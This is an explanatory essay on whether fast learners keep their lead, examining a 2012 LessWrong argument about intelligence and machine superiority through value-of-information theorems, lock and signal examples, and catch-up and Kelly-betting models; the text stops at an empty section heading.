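# Diminishing returns to knowledge and the durability of intelligence advantages

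## The question and the argument behind it

Diminishing returns to knowledge means that each further unit of knowledge adds less than the one before. A new doctor gains a great deal from learning to recognise the twenty most common illnesses and much less, on an ordinary day, from learning the next twenty. People who learn unusually fast get ahead early, sometimes by years, but everybody else keeps learning too, and in time most of them learn what matters most. The question is whether the fast learners stay ahead after that, or whether further knowledge and ability then add so little that the lead fades.

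*Core knowledge* is the knowledge that most competent practitioners in a domain share and that is enough to handle most ordinary cases. *Convergence* occurs when the performance gap between people shrinks as they gain experience. A *durable advantage* is a lead that persists after rivals have had ample time to learn the same domain.

*Cognitive ability* is what broad mental tests measure. Testers usually report it as an IQ, on a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 15. About one person in six scores above 115, one in eleven above 120 and one in a hundred above 135. A score of 75 is near the fifth percentile.

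### An argument from 2012

One version of the case for convergence comes from *The Futility of Intelligence*, a 2012 post by the user XiXiDu on LessWrong, a discussion site for people interested in reasoning and artificial intelligence. People kept writing that a future machine would beat humans because of its superior intelligence, and XiXiDu thought this explained nothing. XiXiDu suggested removing the word "intelligence" from such claims, or replacing it with "magic", to see whether any prediction changes.

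Yvain, the pen name of the blogger Scott Alexander, answered that "intelligent" works much like "fast". Saying that a cheetah won a race because it was fast rules out a head start or lazy competitors, and saying that General Lee won battles because he was intelligent rules out numbers, better weapons or luck. In *Reply to Yvain on ‘The Futility of Intelligence’*, XiXiDu granted that the word has some explanatory power, but held that it was too vague to use for estimating how likely or how big a machine's advantage would be.

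Another commenter thought XiXiDu had overreached but saw some merit in the complaint, partly because luck is hard to rule out. Among equally competent generals, one in sixteen would win four evenly matched battles in a row by chance, and could then explain at length how he did it. A reader replied that if skill and luck were equally likely beforehand, such a record would make skill about 93 percent probable. The commenter asked how common such skill was in the first place, which greatly affects the result. If one in a hundred of 1,600 generals has a gift that guarantees victory, 16 will win all four battles through the gift and about 99 through luck, so a general with a perfect record has roughly a 14 percent chance of being gifted. Investment companies exploit the same confusion between luck and skill when they quietly close their losing funds and advertise the survivors.

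The commenter then turned to what intelligence would be good for even when it was real. The argument has four premises:

1. Further information is worth less once a person knows the core.
2. Intelligence is mainly speed in acquiring and using information.
3. Other people reach the same core later.
4. Prodigies who rise early and then fade are what the other premises would lead one to expect.

The commenter framed the claim about further information in terms of the *value of information*, which in decision theory is how much better an agent expects to do by learning something before acting than by acting on what it already knows. Suppose one of two roads has a jam that adds 30 minutes, and a driver has no idea which. A driver who guesses will be delayed 15 minutes on average. A radio report that is right nine times in ten cuts the expected delay to 3 minutes, so the report is worth 12 minutes.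 After that, even a perfect second report can't be worth more than 3. The argument holds only if most knowledge, in most fields, behaves like those radio reports.

In the claim about speed, the commenter treated IQ as the rate at which a person picks up and uses information and "mindware", meaning reusable ways of thinking such as a statistical rule or the habit of checking one's assumptions. If that is all intelligence is, its benefit comes largely from learning things sooner. The quick learner collects the valuable information first and does very well for a while. Once the slower learners have caught up on the basics, the former prodigy is, in the commenter's words, "pretty similar to everyone else with the same core knowledge".

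The commenter put all this forward as a hypothesis. Most people on the site thought it was almost certainly false, and the commenter's stated aim was to make them less certain.

### The visitor from a duplicate Earth

The argument relied heavily on a thought experiment about a second Earth, with the same geography and ecology as ours, where people live to 140 and can hold fifteen items in working memory. Working memory is what a person can hold in mind at one moment, and psychologists have traditionally put its size at about seven items, give or take two. People on the second Earth routinely stay in school until 45 and leave with what we'd call encyclopedic knowledge. One of them, aged 50 but looking 25, arrives on our Earth.

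The commenter wrote that the visitor might take over the world, or might dabble in left-wing politics, briefly make the news after an arrest at a rally, and "after that, nothing". If the value of information falls off in general, the commenter expected the second outcome. That description fits William James Sidis, who attended Harvard as a child. Harvard Magazine recounts his arrest at a 1919 May Day parade and his later job as a $23-a-week clerk.

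The story doesn't quite match the argument, because it gives the visitor more than speed. A person who can hold fifteen things in mind may follow a proof or a plan that nobody else can follow at any pace, and extra decades of schooling add time as well as quickness. The *learning rate* is how much performance improves per unit of practice or experience, and the *ceiling* is the best performance that a task allows or that a given learner can reach. A faster learner's lead shrinks if everyone has the same ceiling, but a learner with a higher personal ceiling can keep a lead unless performance reaches the task's limit first.

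Sidis is also a single case, and he is famous because he disappointed people. Newspapers had followed him since boyhood as a *prodigy*, a child who performs at or near an adult professional level in a demanding domain. Venkatesh Rao, in *Moar Trash-talking Singularitarianism* (2021), drew a similar lesson from the sad or unimpressive lives of people with record IQ scores. But people who become known for a score have often not become known for anything else. A brilliant child who goes on to a long career in mathematics is remembered as a mathematician rather than as a prodigy.

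The commenter also offered a second explanation for disappointing lives, unrelated to information. Citing Grady Towers's reanalysis of the Terman study, a long follow-up of Californian children with high IQs, the commenter guessed that an IQ above about 135 for men and 125 for women tends to bring loneliness and trouble working with others. The effect would vanish if everyone else were equally bright. Even good evidence that prodigies fade would therefore not show whether they had run out of useful things to learn or had too few people to talk to.

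### Whether life allows perfect play

A more radical suggestion underlies the claim about information. Chess has a best possible line of play for each side, whether or not anybody knows it. Researchers have worked out how to force at least a draw in checkers, so a person with the solution can draw against an opponent of unlimited intelligence. The commenter attributed this to the game itself rather than to the person's intelligence.

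The commenter asked whether an occupation, or "dealing with reality in general", might be like that. Doing it well might take only a finite set of fairly ordinary skills, such as some tit-for-tat in dealing with other people, some operations research (the mathematics of scheduling and allocation), and a good feel for how objects move. A person would then need enough ability to learn and apply those skills, and any further ability would do little more than save time. As a hint that humans might already be fairly close to that level, the commenter pointed to bright people who master a profession, get bored and switch to another.

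The hint is weak because boredom shows only that someone has reached the standard the profession rewards, which may be far below the best possible performance. The commenter also conceded that a perfect strategy might not fit into a human head without enlarging the brain. This weakens the argument more than it seems to, because if only a fifteen-slot mind can hold the strategy, the visitor keeps the lead for good. Perfect play supports the case for convergence only if ordinary people can learn it and recognise it as good.

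### The reply from lesser minds

Yvain replied by considering lower levels of intelligence. A dog would make a terrible general, and so, to lessening degrees, would a chimpanzee, a five-year-old child and probably a healthy adult with an IQ of 75. Training doesn't close the gap, since a dog would learn nothing from hearing Clausewitz's *On War*. Humans didn't evolve a special faculty for chess or submarine warfare, so whatever lets them beat apes at both must be fairly general. Greater intelligence keeps improving performance up to IQ 100, and Yvain saw no reason for the gains to stop there. On this view, anyone who thinks they stop near the top of the human range needs to explain why they would stop at that point.

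A reader of *why i am skeptical of an intelligence explosion* made the same point more strongly, saying that returns to intelligence seem to accelerate up to the level of a smart human. The reader was responding to the suspicion that intelligence might "quickly" hit diminishing returns and that adding more might take more resources than it returns. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* raises the same suspicion. The fossil record offers one way to check it. *New report: Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), an outline of a long essay by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, lists among its topics how human evolution would have looked different if extra cognition had brought diminishing returns.

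The commenter replied to Yvain that studies linking IQ to income or long life draw mostly on the middle of the curve, where there are plenty of people with scores of 90 and 110 to compare. The dispute is about the upper end, where there are few people.

Another difficulty with the dog example is that a dog can't learn the core of generalship at all, whereas the argument for convergence concerns people who can. *The Limits of Intelligence and Me*, another LessWrong post, makes roughly this argument: each field requires some minimum of intelligence, and beyond that minimum, more intelligence helps less than expertise does. Its author grew up expecting to win at anything mental, then took up the strategy game StarCraft and lost nearly every online match to people who had played far more. The story is a fair warning against trusting cleverness alone, but it doesn't show whether an intelligence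 advantage lasts, since the author never reports playing as much as those opponents had and then comparing results. The post also covers only differences between humans and leaves open what a much greater intelligence could do.

So Yvain's reply puts the burden of proof on those who expect diminishing returns. The relationship holds from dogs to average adults, which is some reason to expect it to continue at higher levels of intelligence. A good general explanation of why it would weaken there would have to come from the nature of the tasks or from data on very able people.

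### What the numbers can hide

Much of that data comes as correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Its square is the *share of variance explained*, the fraction of the spread in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from the other accounts for. If ability and some outcome have a correlation of 0.3, ability explains 9 percent of the variance in that outcome.

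Even nine percent matters at the extremes. If IQ and the outcome jointly follow a bell curve, a person with an IQ of 130 has about a 7 percent chance of being in the top 2.3 percent for the outcome, compared with just under 2 percent for a person of average IQ.

A correlation also averages over the whole range of ability. If achievement rises steeply up to IQ 115 and then levels off, the correlation can be the same as if it rose gently throughout, so a correlation alone can't show whether extra ability still helps at the top. It therefore can't test the *threshold hypothesis*, the claim that ability above some level, often put at IQ 120, no longer improves achievement. Diminishing returns is the weaker claim that each additional point still improves achievement, but by less than the one before, so the ablest people stay ahead by a smaller margin per point.

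Whether returns to ability diminish depends partly on the units. Test-makers space IQ scores to fit a bell curve, so the step from 100 to 115 may not be the same amount of ability as the step from 115 to 130. The units used for outcomes matter too. If salaries at three evenly spaced ability levels are $50,000, $60,000 and $71,000, returns are rising in dollars ($10,000, then $11,000) but falling in percentage terms (20%, then about 18%).

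*Selection bias* can be a worse problem. This distortion arises when researchers study people picked by a criterion related to what they want to explain. Suppose a college admits applicants who have either very high test scores or an outstanding portfolio. Among its students, those with lower scores will tend to have better portfolios, so ability will look useless or even harmful, though it may be neither among applicants as a whole.

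### Three senses of a lasting advantage

People who argue about whether an advantage lasts often mean different things by "advantage". Some mean a higher level of skill, measured by performance on the task itself, such as how many diagnoses a doctor gets right. Others mean a persistent lead over rivals, which also depends on how well the other doctors do. Still others mean better results in life, such as income, patents, health or contentment.

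A person's skill, lead over others, rank and earnings can move in different directions. A doctor may keep improving for thirty years while colleagues improve faster. Two runners' times may get closer every season while the same one keeps winning. A large, permanent advantage at something nobody pays for will not show up in a person's earnings.

The 2012 argument switches between these senses. Its claim that others reach the core later concerns the lead over rivals, but its story of the faded prodigy concerns results in life. A clerk's wage is poor evidence of the clerk's mathematical ability. The same switch happened later in the thread, after a participant cited studies in which higher ability predicted more degrees and patents even among the gifted. The commenter accepted that these findings counted against diminishing returns, but added that patents and money don't necessarily make people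 happy or sociable.

Each premise calls for its own kind of evidence.

| Premise | Evidence that bears on it | Main weakness of that evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Further information is worth less once a person knows the core | Mathematical results; experiments and contests that give people more information before they judge | Proofs hold only under their assumptions; experiments are short and their tasks narrow |
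| Intelligence is mainly speed | Studies of practice and job experience that track both learning rates and final levels | Slow learners often quit, which leaves an unusual group to compare |
| Others reach the same core later | Comparisons of workers after years in the same job; long-run records of markets and research fields | Rivals change along with the field, and so does the core |
| Fading prodigies are what the argument predicts | Follow-ups of gifted children; childhood histories of world-class adults; data on whole populations | Fading has many causes, and very able people are rare |

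Tasks in which machines have surpassed the best people offer a test of the suggestion about perfect play. They can show how much room for improvement the top human players had, although a game with fixed rules may be a poor guide to a profession that lacks them.

The argument depends most on the claim about further information. If knowledge beyond the core stays valuable, the fast learner will already have moved further ahead by the time rivals reach the core, and the gap may never close.

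## Mathematical results on the value of further information

Part of the claim about further information is a mathematical question, once somebody has described the decision exactly. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *All Substitution Is Local*, use the standard description. It lists the states the world might be in, the actions open to a person, and the payoff of each action in each state. A belief gives every state a probability. An action's expected payoff is its average payoff weighted by those probabilities, and V(belief) stands for the expected payoff of the best action. The value of information of a signal is then

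VoI = expected V(belief after the signal) − V(belief before the signal)

The expectation averages over the signal's possible outcomes, each weighted by how likely the person thinks it is. For the driver's radio report, the formula gives the same 12 minutes as before.

### Why free information cannot hurt a lone ideal reasoner

For an ideal reasoner who acts alone, this value is never negative. The statistician I. J. Good published a three-page proof in 1967, and *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets it out step by step. A person who sees the signal can pick the best action for each outcome, or the same action every time, and so expects to do at least as well as someone who has to pick one action without seeing it. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise national income, which can do at least as well by choosing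 the best tax regime for each US state as by choosing a single regime for the whole country. The signal is worth something only if no single action is best for all its outcomes.

Others had reached the result before Good. Frank Ramsey left an unpublished note on it, Leonard Savage proved it in 1954, and Torsell found a forerunner in a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson. Hosiasson imagined a card drawn from a full pack and laid face down. It has a 3 in 13 chance of being a court card (a jack, queen or king). But the card has a mark on its back, and only one in five of the marked cards is a court card. Both probabilities are correct given the facts they rest on, so Hosiasson asked why we should prefer the one that uses the mark. She answered that over a series of bets, a person who takes more facts into account expects to gain at least as much as someone who uses fewer.

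In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) proved that if adding random noise to one instrument's readings can imitate the readings of another, the first instrument is at least as good for every decision, whatever the payoffs. Most pairs of sources can't be ranked this way. For example, a medical test that rarely misses a disease but often raises false alarms is better for some decisions, and worse for others, than a test that often misses the disease but rarely raises false alarms.

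Good's theorem requires that getting the information take no money, time or other resources, and that looking not change the facts that decide whether an action succeeds. It also holds only in expectation, since a reliable tip can still be wrong. Ahmed and Salow describe a case in which they think the theorem fails. A clock has 60 positions, no markings and a single hand. A glance can place the hand only to within one position, so if it points at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, and the viewer can't tell exactly which three positions remain. Two of the three are even, so the evidence favours an even number when the true number is odd, and an odd number when it is even. Someone who could buy a 60-cent bet on odd or on even, each paying $1, would buy the losing bet after looking and lose 60 cents. Good's proof assumes that possible observations don't overlap in this way. Philosophers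 dispute whether a glance really gives overlapping evidence like this, and the example is narrow.

The restriction to a lone decision-maker matters more in practice, because information can hurt a group. Neighbours can agree to share the cost of a fire as long as nobody knows whose house will burn. If everyone finds out in advance, the agreement collapses. Judged before anyone knew whose house would burn, all of them may have been better off without the information.

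So an ideal reasoner has no reason to refuse free knowledge. But the results differ on whether each further piece adds less than the one before.

### Repeated signals about one question

Suppose there are two equally likely states, a payoff of 1 for naming the right one and 0 otherwise, and independent signals that are each right 80 percent of the time. The best policy is to name the state that most signals indicate and to guess if there is a tie.

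| Signals seen | Chance of a correct choice | Gain from the latest signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.300 |
| 2 | 0.800 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.896 | 0.096 |
| 4 | 0.896 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.942 | 0.046 |
| 6 | 0.942 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.967 | 0.025 |

The second signal is worthless because it can't give the person a reason to change the choice made after the first. If it agrees with the first, the choice stays the same, and if it disagrees, the odds return to even and the person may as well keep the original choice. A third signal can break the tie, so it is worth more than the second. Even in this very favourable case, the gains don't always shrink from one signal to the next, though they shrink quickly when counted two signals at a time.

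Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, worked out how quickly such gains shrink in general. They assume finitely many states and actions, and a sample of independent signals from the same source. The gap between what a person expects to earn after n signals and what full knowledge would bring is then approximately

gap = c × ρⁿ / √n

The constant c depends on the payoffs, the starting belief and the source. ρ (rho) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how hard it is to tell the states apart with that source. For a signal that is right with probability r in both states, ρ is 2√(r(1 − r)), which gives 0.8 for the 80 percent signal, 0.6 for a 90 percent signal and 0.98 for a 60 percent signal. A person with a lot of evidence goes wrong only when an unusually large share of it misleads, and the probability of that falls exponentially as the amount of evidence grows.

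The gain from one more signal has the same form, multiplied by 1 − ρ. Moscarini and Smith proved that after some number of signals, each additional signal is worth less than the one before. Their proof does not cover signals whose evidence always comes in steps of one fixed size. The 80 percent signal is of that type, which is why its even-numbered draws are always worthless.

This is the strongest mathematical support for the 2012 argument, but "eventually" can mean very different numbers of signals. Ignoring the square root, halving the remaining gap takes about three more signals when each is right 80 percent of the time, and about 34 when each is right 60 percent. In a field where each case provides only a little unreliable information, further experience could stay valuable for a whole career before the exponential decline became noticeable.

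Moscarini and Smith also found that when the price of signals is low enough, a buyer will want fewer from a very good source than from a worse one, because the first few leave so little to learn. With more than two possible states, nearly all of the remaining loss from imperfect information comes from the pair of states that is hardest to tell apart using that source. For a doctor with a great deal of evidence, nearly all of this loss would come from confusing the two most similar illnesses, so in this model further knowledge is valuable mainly if it helps distinguish them.

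In the same figures, how long a lead lasts depends on whether it is measured by accuracy or by mistakes. Suppose one person always has four more signals than a rival. When the rival has one signal and the leader five, the leader is 14 percentage points more accurate and makes 29 percent as many mistakes. When they have three and seven, the lead in accuracy has halved to 7 points, but the leader still makes only 32 percent as many mistakes. As both gain more signals, the lead in accuracy shrinks towards zero, while the ratio of the leader's mistakes to the rival's rises towards 41 percent.

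### When the questions get finer

Moscarini and Smith contrast their result with one that the statistician Enno Mammen published in 1986. For each n, Mammen considered the largest possible gain from having n + 1 observations instead of n, across all starting beliefs and all payoffs between −1 and 1. This maximum falls only in proportion to 1/n. At a hundred observations, 1/n is one hundredth, while ρⁿ/√n for a source with ρ of 0.8 is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

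Moscarini and Smith attribute the difference to keeping their decision-maker's beliefs and payoffs fixed as the sample grows, but that can't be the whole explanation. If the list of states is fixed and finite, the gap shrinks exponentially for every starting belief and every set of payoffs in that range. The slow decline requires states that can be arbitrarily close together.

For example, 100 tosses are enough to tell a coin that lands heads 45 percent of the time from one that lands heads 55 percent of the time with about 84 percent accuracy, and one more toss adds roughly 0.12 percentage points. After 10,000 tosses, the answer is nearly certain and another toss adds almost nothing. But telling 49.5 percent from 50.5 percent with the same 84 percent accuracy takes 10,000 tosses, and one more then adds about 0.0012 percentage points. That gain is a hundredth of the earlier one, after a hundred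 times as many tosses, which is the 1/n rate.

Returns diminish in both cases, but at very different speeds. A clerk who answers the same question every day is like somebody who keeps testing the first pair of coins. A researcher who moves to a finer question as soon as the last is settled is closer to Mammen's case.

### Information that is worth nothing at first

In 1984 the economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz showed that the first small amount of information can have no value. *Another Look at the Radner-Stiglitz Nonconcavity in the Value of Information* (Chade and Schlee, 2001) restates and extends the theorem. If a signal's quality can rise smoothly from pure noise, and a decision-maker's best action changes only gradually as the signal improves, then the marginal value of information is zero at the start. If the information is ever useful, its value must therefore rise at an increasing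 rate over some range, which is the opposite of diminishing returns.

This is because the person has already chosen the best action for their current belief. A small adjustment from that action improves the payoff roughly in proportion to the square of the adjustment's size, so a signal one-tenth as strong is worth about one-hundredth as much.

*Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (Whitmeyer, 2024) explains that when a person has only a few actions to choose from, each action is best over a range of beliefs, and information that doesn't move the person out of that range is worthless. Someone who is already 80 percent sure of the answer gains nothing from a new source that is right 60, 70 or even 80 percent of the time, because they would ignore it whenever it disagreed with them. Above 80 percent, each extra percentage point of accuracy in the source makes the decision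 one percentage point more accurate.

This partly supports the case for convergence. Once people know the core well enough to be confident, weak further evidence adds no value. Strong evidence is still valuable, but a person who gives up after a few weak hints will never learn this.

In *The Demand for Information*, Keppo, Moscarini and Smith (2005) combined the results for small and large amounts of information in a single two-state model, measuring information as the precision of a continuous noisy reading. Its marginal value starts at zero, rises to a peak and then falls, eventually exponentially. If the price rises far enough, demand drops suddenly from a sizeable amount to zero. On average, the smallest amount worth buying costs more than 2.5 percent of what is at stake.

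The marginal value of information does not always start at zero. The first 80 percent signal in the table was valuable because the person began exactly undecided, so any evidence could tip the choice. Chade and Schlee give another exception, in which a weak source usually reveals little but occasionally produces a conclusive clue. *A tight sufficient condition for Radner-Stiglitz nonconcavity in the value of information* (Michel De Lara and Laurent Gilotte, 2007) identifies a property of the information alone that makes the first small amount worthless whatever a person's preferences. Without that property, the first small amount is valuable to someone with suitable payoffs.

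Chade and Schlee asked whether the result arises only from how one measures the amount of information. They concluded that changing the units doesn't remove the problem once learning has a cost. If a little study costs more than it brings in but a lot of study is profitable, measuring study in different units won't change which amounts are worthwhile.

### Locks and open-ended stakes

Trying to open a three-digit combination lock in one attempt shows increasing returns to information. A person who knows none of the digits succeeds with probability 0.001. Knowing one digit raises this to 0.01, two to 0.1, and all three to 1. The digits add 0.009, 0.09 and 0.9, so each is worth ten times as much as the one before. Returns increase in a similar way in any task where one missing or false piece ruins the result, such as a proof.

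Returns diminish steeply if the person may keep trying and only wants to save time, even though the lock and the facts about it are the same as before. The expected number of attempts falls from 500.5 to 50.5, then to 5.5 and finally to 1, so learning the first digit saves 450 attempts, the second 45 and the third 4.5. The 2012 argument treats intelligence mainly as speed, and it fits tasks that allow retries much better than tasks that allow one attempt.

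The lock's digits are different pieces of knowledge, but Chade and Schlee show that repeated readings from a single source can also add more value each time when the stakes have no upper limit. In their example, a person chooses a stake a of any size. The payoff is 2a in the good state and 2a − a² in the bad state, where a large stake loses heavily. Each observation is a noisy reading that averages 0 in the good state and 1 in the bad one, with a standard deviation of 1. If the two states start out equally likely, the expected payoff is 2 without any readings, 2.86 after one, 5.19 after two and 11.54 after three. The gains keep growing without limit because greater confidence justifies a larger stake, and a larger stake makes the next reading more valuable.

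Nobody has unlimited stakes, and a payoff with a ceiling can't rise at an increasing rate for ever. But Chade and Schlee also constructed versions with bounded payoffs in which returns still increase over part of the range. An investor who can put more money behind a better-founded judgement is in a similar position up to a point, even without small advantages compounding over time.

### Who chooses what comes next

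Whitmeyer studied the case in which a person can choose the form that information takes. The amount of information is how far the signal is expected to move the person's beliefs, commonly measured by the expected fall in entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. For each amount, Whitmeyer identified the signal that would help the decision most. Returns to information chosen in this way never increase, and they strictly diminish if only two actions are worth considering.

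The proof works by mixing two amounts of information. A person could toss a coin and use a small amount if it lands heads and a large amount if it lands tails. On average, this uses the midpoint of the two amounts and gives the midpoint of their values. The best signal of that average size must be at least as good, so the curve of value against amount never falls below the straight line joining any two of its points.

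In the lock example, most of the increasing returns disappear when the same amount of information is packaged differently. Each digit carries a third of the total information. A source that reveals the whole code one time in three, and otherwise reveals nothing, provides as much information on average as one digit. Someone with that source can open the lock about 33 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for someone who knows a single digit.

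Whitmeyer then did the reverse, choosing the least helpful signal for each amount of information. With finitely many states and actions, small amounts of information are then worth nothing from almost any starting belief, and returns almost never diminish over the whole range.

Ordinary learning falls between these extremes. Teachers and textbook writers try to put the most useful material first, and to the extent that they succeed, later material will look less valuable. That decline would result from the ordering and wouldn't show that the subject runs out of useful things to know. It also gives little guidance about fields where nobody yet knows which facts will matter. When facts are useful only together, like the digits of a code, even a good teacher usually has to teach them one at a time.

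### Sources that raise each other's value

Economists call two sources of information substitutes if having one lowers the value of the other, and complements if having one raises it. The digits of the lock are complements. The case for convergence holds only if most knowledge outside the core is a substitute for the core, or at least doesn't become more valuable once the core is known.

Shah and colleagues found a condition that separates many of the cases. Their worked example is abstract, but it can represent a doctor choosing among three treatments for three possible illnesses, with the following payoffs.

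| | Illness 1 | Illness 2 | Illness 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 12 | 0 | 3 |
| Treatment 2 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Treatment 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

The doctor starts with probabilities of 1/11, 2/11 and 8/11 for illnesses 1, 2 and 3, so treatment 3 is the best choice. A test for illness 1 comes back positive three times in four if the patient has that illness and one time in four otherwise. Treatment 3 remains best whatever the result, so the test has no value on its own.

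An equally accurate test for illness 2 has a small value. After a positive result, treatment 2 has an expected payoff of 6.4, compared with 6.2 for treatment 3. The doctor gains 0.2 when the result is positive, which happens in 15 cases out of 44, so the test's value is 3/44, or about 0.068.

Now suppose the doctor first runs the test that could not change the treatment by itself. It comes back negative 31 times in 44, and a negative result makes illness 1 very unlikely. If the test for illness 2 is then positive, treatment 2 beats treatment 3 by about 0.35 instead of 0.2. If the first test is positive, the second can no longer change the treatment. Averaged over both possibilities, the second test is now worth 15/176, or about 0.085, a quarter more than it was worth without the first test.

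Shah and colleagues proved that if one source can't move a person's belief out of the range where the current action is best, it never lowers the value of another source. For independent sources, this follows from Good's result that free information never has negative value. The first source's effect on the value of the second equals what the first is worth to someone who will also have the second, minus what it is worth alone. A source that can't change the action is worth nothing alone, so the effect can't be negative.

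One source of information can lower another's value only if it can change the decision. With the same tests and payoffs but starting probabilities of 5/12, 5/12 and 1/6, the choice is between treatments 1 and 2, and both tests bear on it. Each test is worth 2.5 on its own, but after either one, the other is worth only 3/32, or about 0.09, which is an extreme case of diminishing returns. With a third set of starting probabilities, both tests can change the treatment, but each still raises the other's value because they bear on different choices. The test for illness 1 can switch the doctor to treatment 1, and the test for illness 2 can switch the doctor to treatment 2.

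The guarantee relies on a fixed list of actions. If the doctor could adjust a dose continuously, any shift in belief would change the best dose slightly, so there would be no range in which a source leaves the decision unchanged.

The value of a new fact therefore depends on what else a person knows, which matters when comparing fast and slow learners. A doctor who has studied a rare disease that seemed useless to learn about may gain more than a colleague from the next lecture they both attend. Rivals may also never learn the facts that would make later ones worthwhile. Shah and colleagues link their result to a model by Annie Liang and Xiaosheng Mu in which a community stops consulting a source too soon because it adds little to what members currently believe.

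### How much of the premise is a theorem

The 2012 commenter's radio reports were repeated, independent signals about one fixed question with limited stakes. Moscarini and Smith proved that the returns to such signals eventually diminish. But further information is not always worth less once a person knows the core. If everyone in the trade knew two digits of the lock, the third would still be worth more than both.

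A weaker claim holds for every decision. The total value of all further information can't exceed the gap between what a person expects to achieve now and what they would expect to achieve with full knowledge. If the core settles 95 percent of cases, every case counts equally and a wrong answer earns nothing, all remaining knowledge can add at most 5 percentage points. This limits only the total, so the next two facts could add nothing and the third all five points. The limit is also higher when the unsettled cases matter more. If each matters a hundred times as much as a settled one, the unsettled 5 percent accounts for about 84 percent of the total value, so a person who knows only the core still has most of that value to gain.

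## Models of when an advantage lasts

The limit on the value of further knowledge applies to each person separately. Whether a fast learner stays ahead also depends on their rivals and on whether the field changes while they all learn. Small models with invented numbers can illustrate how much these factors matter.

### Catching up in a field that stands still

Suppose a field contains a fixed stock of knowledge, and each learner continuously closes a constant share of the gap between what they know and all there is to know. A learner with a yearly rate r has then mastered this share of the field after t years:

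mastery = 1 − e^(−rt)

If a fast learner has a rate of 0.2 and a slow learner a rate of 0.1, the gap between them is widest after about seven years, when the fast learner has mastered 75 percent of the field and the slow learner 50 percent. After thirty years they have mastered 99.8 and 95 percent, which is the convergence expected from the 2012 argument.

Other measures of the same lead, however, keep growing. The slow learner reaches 50 percent mastery three and a half years later than the fast learner, but 95 percent mastery fifteen years later. After thirty years, the slow learner also has twenty times as much left to learn, so if mistakes come from what a person hasn't learned, a lead measured by mistakes again lasts longer than one measured by accuracy.

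The two-to-one ratio is an assumption. Real learning rates have to come from measurement, and if they differ by less, so does mastery.

### A field that keeps moving

The economists Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, built a version of this model in which the target moves. The best available technology improves at a constant rate λ (lambda). The technology that firms actually use closes a constant share φ (phi) of the remaining gap each year, and φ is larger when managers are better educated. In the long run,

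technology in use ÷ best available technology = φ / (φ + λ)

The gap disappears if technology stops improving (λ = 0), however slowly people learn, but it settles at a fixed proportion and never closes if technology keeps improving.

The same equation describes a person whose knowledge goes out of date. If knowledge becomes obsolete at a rate of 0.1 a year, the fast learner settles at 0.2/0.3, or 67 percent of current knowledge, and the slow learner at 0.1/0.2, or 50 percent. Both keep studying, but at these levels new learning only replaces what has become obsolete. The fast learner's lead peaks at 21 percentage points after about seven years, then declines towards 17 points and stays there.

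Faster change doesn't always widen the gap between a fast learner and a slow one. If knowledge goes out of date at a rate of 0.01 a year, they settle at 95 and 91 percent. At 0.5 a year, they settle at 29 and 17 percent, a lead of 12 points, although the fast learner now knows 1.7 times as much as the slow one.

Nelson and Phelps based the model on American farming, where better-educated farmers tended to adopt profitable innovations earlier. A less educated farmer, who gets less out of technical journals, is prudent to wait until educated friends have tried a technique successfully. Nelson and Phelps granted that part of the correlation may be spurious, since prosperous and progressive families could also afford more schooling. Their model predicts that the advantage of learning quickly will last longer in jobs that keep changing than in routine ones such as running a power saw.

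### When the ceilings differ

In both models, everyone has the same ceiling. If the fast learner could instead master at most 80 percent of a fixed field, while the slow learner could master all of it, the slow learner would overtake the fast one after about 14 years.

| Illustration | After 7 years (fast, slow) | After 30 years (fast, slow) | In the long run (fast, slow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed field, same ceiling | 75%, 50% | 99.8%, 95% | 100%, 100% |
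| Knowledge goes out of date at 0.1 a year | 59%, 38% | 67%, 50% | 67%, 50% |
| Fixed field, fast learner's ceiling at 80% | 60%, 50% | 80%, 95% | 80%, 100% |

If two people instead learn at the same rate of 0.1 but have ceilings of 100 and 80 percent, the gap keeps widening, from 10 percentage points after seven years to 19 after thirty.

Early results can't show whether a learner's advantage comes from a faster rate or a higher ceiling. A learner with a rate of 0.2 and a ceiling of 50 percent starts out gaining 10 points a year, and so does a learner with a rate of 0.1 and a ceiling of 100 percent. A study that stops after a few months would find them almost equal, though the second will eventually know twice as much. For the same reason, a prodigy's early progress is weak evidence of whether the child is only quick or will also go further than others.

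### Edges that compound

In some activities, the gains from one success increase the stake in the next, and small differences in skill can grow very large. Kelly (1956), in *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, studied a gambler who gets advance word of results over an unreliable private wire and can still bet at even money. Betting everything each time gives the highest average winnings, but it leads to ruin as soon as one tip is wrong. If tips are right with probability p, a gambler who stakes a fixed share of capital does best in the long run with a share of 2p − 1. Capital then grows at this rate:

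doublings per bet = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Someone who is right 55 percent of the time doubles their capital about every 138 bets, while someone who is right 60 percent of the time doubles it about every 34. Doubling the edge over a coin toss, from 5 points to 10, makes capital grow about four times as fast.

The difference is much smaller without reinvestment. *The Kelly Criterion*, an online explanation hosted at Stanford, describes a player with $100 who bets $1 on each of 300 tosses of a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. The player can expect to win $60, compared with $30 if the coin landed heads 55 percent of the time. If players instead bet the fraction of their current capital given by the Kelly formula and won the expected number of bets, they would finish with about $42,000 using the 60 percent coin and about $450 using the 55 percent coin.

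Better information doesn't guarantee the lead. A gambler who is right 60 percent of the time but stakes half their capital on every bet will lose half of it about every 20 bets and soon fall behind a more careful gambler who is right 55 percent of the time.

Kelly's result holds only if people can reinvest their profits and choose how much to stake. His counterexample is a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. Most salaried workers are closer to that gambler's position, though their savings and reputation can compound.

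### Chains of steps

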